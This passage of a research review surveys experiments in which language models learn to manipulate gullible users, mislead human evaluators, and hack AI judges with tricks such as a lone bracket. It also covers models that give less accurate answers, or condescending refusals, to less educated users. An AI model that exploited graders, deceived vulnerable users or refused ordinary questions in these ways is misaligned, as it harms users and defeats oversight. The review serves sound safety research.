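The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking-assistance and action-advice, it often didn't flag subtle steering as harmful. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce such replies. The researchers suspect the chatbot extrapolated from the borderline cases that remained. If a reply that sympathises with drinking always scores a little higher than one that gently questions it, training may push the chatbot further in that direction until it recommends drinking.

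A filter is a weaker check than the careful AI judge in the earlier calculation of combined rewards. That judge's score lowered the reward for a bluff, while deleting a conversation removes the reward for harm without penalising it. The version that turned deleted conversations into bad examples did penalise harm, but it didn't solve the problem either.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues also tested their trained chatbots on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer to a quiz question. Another checks whether the model gives kinder feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

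Training on gullible users often had little effect on these scores, even when every user was gullible. When only 2% of users were gullible, the scores didn't differ from the original model's. The test questions contained no notes about a dependent or trusting user, so they never triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved some scores but left most of the harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

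One remedy is to repeat the tests with users' stored notes included. In a discussion below *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, one of the researchers thought such checks could be cheap enough to run regularly on every user's memory, and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour. The colour test suggests replaying the same question with a random sample of real users' notes. That would have found the users with red armbands, whom an auditor looking only for notes about trusting or lonely people would have missed.

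### What the chatbot wrote when asked to reason

In another experiment, the researchers asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. Training had never involved written reasoning, so the reward hadn't directly shaped this reasoning. The chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

It did so even when the notes ruled this out. One invented user had always opposed drugs, and thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill him. In one response the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the notes and argued that he would die without the drug. Only one of 20 responses to this user advised against taking the drug. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

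Some of the chatbot's reasoning described manipulation more openly. When a woman asked about a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, the chatbot wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it planned to use this to its advantage. In a rare case, it listed exploiting a user's vulnerabilities as a goal and did not mention the user's interests.

Such passages link the user's gullibility to a plan for exploiting it, but there are good reasons not to take them at face value as evidence of strategic deception. Williams and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer. Their instructions also pressed the chatbot to keep asking itself why it held each goal, which could have prompted it to invent motives. Under plainer instructions, it had made only vague claims that the advice was for the user's benefit. An arbitrary colour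 also worked as well as a description of a gullible person, so a learned response to a cue is enough to explain the behaviour.

### Repetitions with other models

Williams and colleagues repeated their training on three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in these as well. However, they report the test with a 2% minority only for Llama.

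Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gullible. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to the same message and favours those that score above the others. Gullible users' conversations are therefore never ranked against other users' for inclusion in the training data, which removes the uncertainty about ranking. Models still learned to treat gullible users more harmfully than others, so targeting doesn't require a joint ranking when the groups are equal in size. The researchers didn't test a small minority of gullible users.

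The effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models targeted gullible users less in therapy-talk (correlation with size −0.84) but more in action-advice and political-questions (0.81 and 0.72). Therapy-talk casts the model as a therapist and states each user's vulnerability outright. In the other two settings, the cue is the tone of the user's message. For example, one gullible user in action-advice, an aspiring fashion model, wrote that many successful people in the industry smoked to stay thin.

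To find out why the direction reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop harm from increasing with model size. The results came close to those of therapy-talk only after they also stated the users' traits and removed the differences in tone. They conclude that larger models are better at responding carefully to stated vulnerability, but also better at detecting and exploiting unstated signs of it. The second finding is probably closer to everyday use, since few people say that they are easily led.

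The caution in therapy-talk came from safety training. Two seven-billion-parameter models without this training targeted gullible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But a model's initial behaviour poorly predicted what it would learn. Three models from the Qwen family showed no targeting at the start, and one of them ended up targeting gullible users more than the family's two smallest models did.

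### When the chatbot can't see what users want

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) produced both pooled and targeted exploitation with nearly the same training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users, with the reward determined by how the users felt at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50%.

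They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot sided with 34% of those posters without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three or four points.

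During this training, the chatbot was not told what users wanted, and their opening messages were a weak clue. A classifier using those messages identified users' goals with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbot became more willing to side with everyone, including people who had asked to be told if they were wrong. Across the runs with the most validation-seekers, its support for at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and 13 points when they made no request. It could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for taking the poster's side.

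When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the chatbot instead sided with at least 96% of the at-fault posters who sought validation, and with fewer of the others than it had before training. The users and the training method were the same, so the change in whom it flattered came from stating the goals.

The earlier calculations predicted that a cue would make this difference, but they also predicted a sudden switch to bluffing everyone once trusting raters made up more than about 30% of the invented pool. Zhang and colleagues instead found a gradual rise that began well below that share. The rise may be gradual because conversations differ in how much a chatbot gains by flattering one person and loses by flattering another, so that each kind of conversation has its own threshold.

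Their study also casts some doubt on the colour result. In one run, a meaningless tag marked each type of user, and the chatbot didn't learn to target anyone. But the chatbot had settled on a different way of earning reward in that run, so Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a cue has to be meaningful.

### What the simulated users leave out

No published replication has involved real users or repeated the 2% test on a model as large as current commercial ones. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real people too costly, and ethically doubtful in settings such as addiction.

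The simulated users also differ from credulous evaluators. According to the rater's instructions, the gullible users in therapy-talk wanted approval for a harmful choice, and the rater rewarded replies that gave it. These users weren't overlooking a flaw in the chatbot's advice, so they resemble the business owner who dislikes accurate reviews more than they resemble inattentive C, who can't tell good work from bad. In booking-assistance, users did lack the information to notice a lie, but they all lacked it equally. None of these experiments therefore tests whether a chatbot learns to find the people who are worst at spotting its mistakes.

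The reward also depends on the model that plays the user. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate replies that Llama had already rated as a simulated user. Only 12% of the new ratings were within one point of the old ones, although the two models ranked the replies in a moderately similar order. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares conversations with real and simulated users, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while real users were less so. A simulated user who agrees too easily could make a chatbot's influence look greater than it is. Gullibility could also be easier or harder to identify from a simulated user's second message than from a real user's, so it's unclear how the 75% and 20% would change with real people.

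Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and harmful choices in action-advice lead to pleasant experiences and higher ratings. They argue that the experiments need only show that targeting *can* arise, and that a small minority of real users plausibly gives feedback of this kind. It seems reasonable that such users exist, but that doesn't establish that their messages would identify them as clearly as the written traits did, or that other users would penalise bad advice as reliably as the simulated ones did.

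The experiments were also limited by conversation length, since most of the training covered only one or two replies by the chatbot. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't rise significantly above its level in short ones. They attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve.

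## Training experiments against graders the model cannot tell apart

In those experiments, models could identify gullible users from stored notes or the users' own words. Most AI judges and paid raters reveal far less about themselves, so a model can only exploit the pool of graders as a whole. Several experiments have trained models under these conditions and measured what the graders missed.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

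In the best-known of these experiments, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The rewards imitated human judgment. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

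Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrongful approval, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
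|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 90% |

Wrongful approval rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last, while the models' correctness hardly changed. The reading model learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently where it had previously contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests people thought of. One incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it, but only 27% of the full set.

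In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their total approvals rose by only six points, so they probably approved fewer correct answers than before, as well as more wrong ones. This suggests that they became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

The last column is the most relevant to credulous evaluators. Wen and colleagues checked whether a few susceptible people accounted for the result and found that most evaluators had become less accurate, as one would expect when a model exploits graders it cannot tell apart. But the sample provides little evidence about the most credulous people, because the researchers had hired 45 readers and dropped ten after a trial, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They also note that they did not compare evaluators of different ability.

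### When the model had no way to be right

Much of the effect may come from the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

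When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model settled on a single letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

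The reanalysis covers only the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task, and nobody has repeated the human study with the corrected models. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the reanalysis. They said many companies outside the largest laboratories still shorten texts in training. They also argued that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long document.

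Under either description, the shortened passages put the model in the same position as the earlier case of the bug it cannot fix. A model that has seen a tenth of a story usually can't give a sound answer about it, but this task required it to choose an answer and defend it, so training could reward little except bluffing. Once the model could work out the right answer, accuracy rose along with the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss bluffs of this kind, but it only weakly supports the claim that ordinary training produces them.

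### Errors where the supervisor lacks knowledge

An evaluator is more discerning on some subjects than others, so a model that has only ever had one supervisor could still deceive it selectively on the topics it judges poorly. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern by having weak language models supervise stronger ones.

The weak model, for instance a small version of GPT-2, labelled which of two replies was less harmful, and the strong model learned from its labels. A second training signal conflicted with this goal, either by rewarding harmful choices directly or by adding examples that favoured helpfulness. Yang and colleagues then collected the cases that the strong model got wrong with the second signal but would have got right without it. Their "deception score" is the share of these cases in which a strong model trained on correct labels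 is at least 75% confident and the weak model is not.

In the first set of experiments, the scores were mostly around 20% or higher, and some exceeded 50% when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the strong model became more capable. The share of all cases that only the strong model knew about also rose, but more slowly, so that increase does not fully explain the higher scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more prone to deceiving a supervisor in cases the supervisor does not know about.

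A simpler explanation is that a weak supervisor's labels are least reliable on topics it doesn't know, so the strong model learns least firmly there, and any competing pressure would change its answers there first. This doesn't require the strong model to represent what its supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues tried training only on correct, confident labels, which did not lower the scores. That doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because the filtering also removes most of the examples from the topics the supervisor doesn't know.

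Either way, errors were concentrated where the supervisor was least able to notice them. If the same happens with human raters, a pool of raters who know a lot about cooking but little about tax law would leave more uncorrected errors in a model's tax advice, and any user who asked about tax could encounter them. The experiment measured only which of two replies a model preferred, so it doesn't show how convincing the errors would be.

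### How far a judge's accuracy protects it

Researchers can use AI judges to vary an evaluator's ability while keeping everything else the same. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each judge read the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It was then asked whether the solution was right, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

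Wang measured each judge's ability before training by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The table shows the runs with the smaller model, which solved 33% of a separate set of test problems at the start. A solution counts as accepted if its score passes the threshold at which the judge originally accepted 80% of correct solutions.

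| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted, before → after | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
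| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

With the one-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the model ended up solving almost no problems, while the judge accepted nearly all its answers. The accepted errors looked like ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the table accepted it. Among 220 accepted errors that Wang had classified, 127 began with a wrong plan and 54 with an arithmetic mistake.

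As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead of a judge's approval. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model did not detectably improve. The judges therefore didn't cause the smaller model's failure to improve, although training with the weakest judge probably did cause its collapse.

Wang compared judges with different initial error rates on a scale where 0 means a judge accepts no more wrong solutions than before training and 1 means it accepts all of them. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were more accurate at the start tended to score lower late in training (the rank correlation between initial AUC and late score was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy is not the same as size, though, and judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, depending on their model family.

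The rival explanation is that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the model it grades. Wang crossed models with judges to separate the effect of this gap from that of the judge's accuracy. In one comparison, the smaller model faced the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger model faced the seven-billion-parameter one. The first pairing had the wider gap, which should have protected its judge, yet that judge was exploited 3.5 times sooner. Over all 12 pairings, however, the correlations with accuracy and with the gap were too imprecise to tell apart. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the model they graded, so the results provide little evidence about much weaker judges. Wang cites work by Zachary Kenton and others in which making such a judge even weaker sped up its exploitation.

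The earlier calculations with raters A, B and C held each rater's rate of wrongful approval fixed, and these runs show why that is a weakness. The judge with an AUC of 0.74 would have a d′ of about 0.9, close to careful A's, if its impressions followed normal curves of equal spread. Yet it accepted 45% of wrong solutions at the start of training and 99% by the end. Discernment measured before training describes how well an evaluator catches the mistakes a model makes at that point, but training then favours the mistakes the evaluator misses.

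### Weak and strong graders with the same checklist

Graders that work from a detailed checklist might be harder to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to mark each checklist item as met or not met. A panel of three more capable models marked the same answers but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

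Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's new credit was for work it hadn't done. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed the same rise as the smaller model.

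The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for an item when the answer covered only part of it, read into the answer something it didn't state, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Shared weaknesses help a model exploit a pool of judges it can't tell apart, since a vague paragraph that a weak judge usually credits will also be credited by a strong one now and then.

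A discerning judge is also limited by the checklist it grades with. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers that covered more points and contained more false claims.

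### Which flaw a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model will not necessarily exploit the worst of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) studied much cruder tricks than the fluent errors in Wang's runs. The model was supposed to solve a mathematics problem, and an AI judge compared its answer with the correct one. Some judges also accepted a single opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare assurance that the answer was correct.

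Training can reward a trick only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a trick's exposure as the expected number of times it earns a reward in one training step:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers in a step (256 in their runs), p is how often the model produces the trick before training, and a is how often the judge accepts it.

p was naturally tiny, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in the control runs it never learned to exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed 14 kinds of trick into a short round of preliminary training, with each kind making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. They varied these amounts separately from the judges' weaknesses, so the trick a judge accepted most often was sometimes rare and sometimes common.

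Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often was first in six of these runs, and the trick that the model produced most often was first in two.

A follow-up experiment used only two tricks at a time, pairing one that the judge accepted more often with one that the model produced more often. In one run, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the lone bracket 69% of the time, but the model produced the bracket nearly four times as often. The bracket had the higher exposure, about 4.3 compared with 1.5, and it took hold first. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would take hold first in all six runs of this kind.

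Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Each trick that took hold had first earned a few hundred rewards, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait. In the two runs where the researchers used a fixed rule to block the trick that had originally taken hold, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure covers only the start of training, however, and the first trick doesn't always last. In the run with the bracket, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps later and had replaced the bracket by the end. Once most of the model's answers used the bracket, another trick could spread only if the judge accepted it more often than the bracket. In all six runs where a second trick took hold, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

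Lyu and colleagues also found a case in which the more accurate judge was more vulnerable. On ordinary answers, a judge specially trained to check mathematics was 98% accurate, compared with 93% for its base model. But the math judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. On hard problems, the math judge was exploited in all three runs and the base model in one. Wang's correlation between accuracy and resistance comes from judges without such training. A developer who tests raters only on ordinary mistakes could similarly miss their vulnerability to stranger answers.

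### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

None of the runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even when a trick's exposure was as high as 9.4. On hard problems, an exposure of around 2 was sometimes enough to produce it. Problems counted as hard if the original model had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times.

The explanation lies in how GRPO, the training method, compares answers to the same problem, here in groups of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If q is the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts, each accepted answer gets a weight of

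√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight in its group to pass, but 0.35 if seven pass. A trick that works when every other answer fails therefore changes the model about seven times as much as one that works when nearly all the others pass too.

Early in the runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick had a weight of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues put the average ratio of the hard-problem weight to the easy-problem weight at about 2.6.

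A trick also has to do better than the model's usual answers. When a judge rejects it, its weight is negative, so its average effect depends on

(a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the share of the model's usual answers that the judge accepts. The top of this fraction is the gain from deception used throughout the earlier calculations, with the model's usual answer in place of the honest one. If a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time, the model gains a lot from it on hard problems, where its usual answers pass 20% of the time, and nothing on easy ones, where they pass 65% of the time. In one run, exposure favoured a trick that the judge accepted 30% of the time when usual answers passed 26% of the time. With so small a margin, the trick never spread.

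The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the same principle explains the result for the reading model that had seen only a tenth of the story. Outside mathematics, a question that is hard for the model will often be hard for the evaluator too, so the evaluator would also accept more flawed answers.

### What exposure predicts about a rare credulous rater

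Lyu and colleagues used one judge in each run. The following extension to a pool of evaluators is an inference from their results that no experiment has tested.

Without a cue, the pool's average acceptance takes the place of a single judge's. Let wᵢ be the share of judgments made by evaluators of type i, and aᵢ how often they accept the flaw. Then

exposure = N × p × (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …).

Suppose the pool contains careful raters and a few credulous ones. The model behaves badly in two ways, making a crude claim in 10% of its answers and a polished error in 2%. Credulous raters always accept both, while careful raters always reject the crude claim and accept the polished error 30% of the time. Both groups accept 20% of the model's usual answers.

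| Share of credulous raters | Pool accepts crude claim | Exposure of crude claim | Pool accepts polished error | Exposure of polished error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.5 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.6 | 37% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 25% | 6.4 | 48% | 2.4 |

When 2% of raters are credulous, the polished error has three times the exposure of the crude claim, even though the model makes the crude claim five times as often. Most of the polished error's exposure comes from the careful raters, because there are so many of them. The credulous raters raise the pool's acceptance of the polished error by only about one percentage point, so they have almost no effect on what the model learns.

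With 10% credulous raters, the crude claim has the higher exposure but still wouldn't spread. The pool accepts it 10% of the time and the model's usual answers 20% of the time, so training would discourage it. A flaw that only credulous raters accept can spread only when their share of the judgments exceeds the usual approval rate, which is 20% in this example.

That threshold falls as the task gets harder. If the model's usual answers to a type of problem passed only 1% of the time, a flaw that 2% of raters accepted would have an advantage, but it would spread slowly. At an exposure of 0.5, the timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs gives a delay of roughly 560 steps, although that exposure is well outside the range used to fit the formula. Their runs stopped at 300 steps, but the Meta chatbot experiment described earlier ran for about 10,000. A rare credulous rater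 is therefore most likely to matter in long training runs on tasks that the model nearly always fails.

The result would change if the prompt gave the model a cue about who was likely to grade it. If credulous raters made half of the judgments on one recognisable kind of prompt, raters would accept the crude claim there 50% of the time instead of the usual 20%, and the model could learn to make the claim only on those prompts.

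If the model cannot tell which rater is grading it, longer training should shift it towards flaws that more of the pool accepts, provided it still produces them. In the bottom row of the table, the crude claim would probably spread first. But the pool accepts the polished error almost twice as often, so that error could later replace the crude claim, as "Thought process:" replaced the bracket. The careful raters would then be approving bad answers too.

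Wang's test of whether errors learned against one judge also get past another offers some support for this. Errors that models learned against the weakest Qwen judge were hardly more likely to get past a Llama judge than the models' original errors. Those learned against the two stronger Qwen judges got past it more often, although some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the scoring software had misread. A model trained against careful raters may therefore learn errors that also fool others, while one that has learned only what the most credulous rater will accept may have learned few that do.

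## Tests of whether finished models adjust to the person they face

Training experiments show what a model can learn from simulated users and from graders it cannot tell apart. Researchers test whether finished models already treat people differently by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the information it has about the person asking.

### Less accurate answers for less educated users

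In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated" before asking models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They were testing for what they called sandbagging, where a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user seems less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out that the earlier study used only one set of questions, tested no publicly available model, and didn't report how the models answered when given no information about the user.

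Their own study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. Each model answered 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions, all multiple-choice. A short biography of the user came before each question, except in a control condition.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than in the control condition. On the science questions, only Claude's accuracy clearly fell. Accuracy dropped most for users who had little education and also spoke English as a second language.

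Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% in the control condition. GPT-4 and Llama refused them no more often than they refused other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers about nuclear power, female health and the September 11 attacks from less educated Iranian or Russian users.

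Language models wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that this produced caricatures that may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary conversation.

### Imitation, caution or exploitation

A model could give some people worse answers because it imitates human prejudice, rather than to exploit them. Native English speakers tend to see non-native speakers as less educated, intelligent and trustworthy, and a model trained on human writing could pick up the same attitude. Claude's use of mock dialect fits this explanation well.

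Misplaced caution is another possibility. In one refusal, Claude said that a question's technical terms seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village, and that it didn't want to guess and risk misleading them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage a model from answering when it might misinform the user, even if it knows the answer and gives it to other users.

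They also propose a mechanism close to targeted exploitation. Raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training could teach a model to give less educated people less accurate answers when it has cues to their education.

Refusing to answer and mocking the user are poor ways to win approval, so most of Claude's behaviour is evidence against exploitation. The wrong answers are harder to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy fell significantly on TruthfulQA, where many wrong options are popular misconceptions, but not on the science questions. A reward for confirming people's beliefs would produce that pattern, but so would imitation if the model associates less educated people with text that repeats those misconceptions.

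Testing a model before and after training on human ratings would help to distinguish between prejudice absorbed from human writing and exploitation of raters. The prejudice should already be present before that training, while the exploitation should appear or grow afterwards. The 2024 study tested only finished models.

### Credulous and sceptical users

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly varied how credulous the user seemed by putting a one-sentence description of the user before factual questions with a single right answer. For a question about where a scientist had studied medicine, the credulous user was described as a casual Wikipedia reader who accepts biographical information without checking it, and the sceptical user as a medical historian who insists on official university records. The models also had a standing instruction to be objective and accurate.

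The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the five question sets. TriviaQA covers fairly easy general knowledge, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts.

| Model and questions | No description | Sceptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3, TriviaQA | 87.6% | 78.3% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, TriviaQA | 89.5% | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, TriviaQA | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
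| Claude Sonnet 3, SimpleQA | 12.2% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, SimpleQA | 13.1% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, SimpleQA | 31.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% |

Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3.5 were significantly less accurate for credulous users than for sceptical ones in five of their ten comparisons across the five sets. Sonnet 3.5, the most capable of the three models, showed no significant difference on any set.

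Sonnet 3's 29-point gap on TriviaQA is large, but its replies don't look like attempts to exploit anyone. It often lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering. On SimpleQA, Sonnet 3.5 lost about half its accuracy with both credulous and sceptical users, whereas a model exploiting credulity should have answered the sceptical users more accurately.

Irrelevant descriptions of the user also disrupted the models' answers. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a randomly chosen description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know the answer to a question it could answer without the description. In another case, a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and the model declined to help with illegal activities.

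Users with less expertise did not always get worse answers either. Sonnet 3 answered 49% of biomedical research questions correctly when the user was, for example, a high-school student preparing a science project, and 45% when the user was a specialist. On expert-level science questions, it scored 33% for the student and 38% for the specialist. Reading level had a more consistent effect on the biomedical questions, where Sonnet 3 scored 41% for advanced readers and 31% for beginners.

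These questions are also a poor test for exploitation. According to the earlier calculations, a model benefits from deceiving a user only when it has no good answer or the truth is unwelcome. On TriviaQA, the models usually know the answer, so they have nothing to gain from a false one. SimpleQA is more suitable, because the models usually can't answer correctly. A model that exploited credulity would give the credulous user a confident guess and tell the sceptic that it didn't know. The accuracy scores can't show this, because they count a wrong guess the same as an admission of not knowing.

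### Newer models and the way people reveal themselves

Several studies from 2026 test newer models, but none repeats the 2024 experiment on education. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that research still consistently finds differences in the quality of responses to users of different backgrounds. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave models 30 requests for career advice on behalf of each identity group and found no refusals. The tone of the replies varied, but the groups that received more polite replies differed from model to model.

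Models also respond differently depending on how a person reveals a trait. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who stated an identity with users whose dialect implied one, using two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and requests about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black, but refusals fell almost to zero when the request was in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Replies to these dialects were also slightly closer to a reference text than replies to standard English, but more negative in tone on sensitive topics.

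This resembles the training experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, in which larger models were careful with users who stated a vulnerability but exploited users who only showed signs of one. A persona test that announces the user's weakness may therefore make a model more cautious than it would be with the same person in an ordinary chat. However, Haq and Saldías found that models gave dialect speakers less guarded replies, not more deceptive ones.

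### Guessing a person's traits from their writing

If users don't describe themselves, a model has to infer who they are. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models attribute demographic traits to people from their questions alone. They did so at a stable rate across repeated runs, which the study takes as a sign of built-in assumptions, though these can still be wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could match written answers to the writers' ages. Some made severe errors, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The study used only three items, all about happiness, and had no human judges for comparison, so it can't show how often such errors occur.

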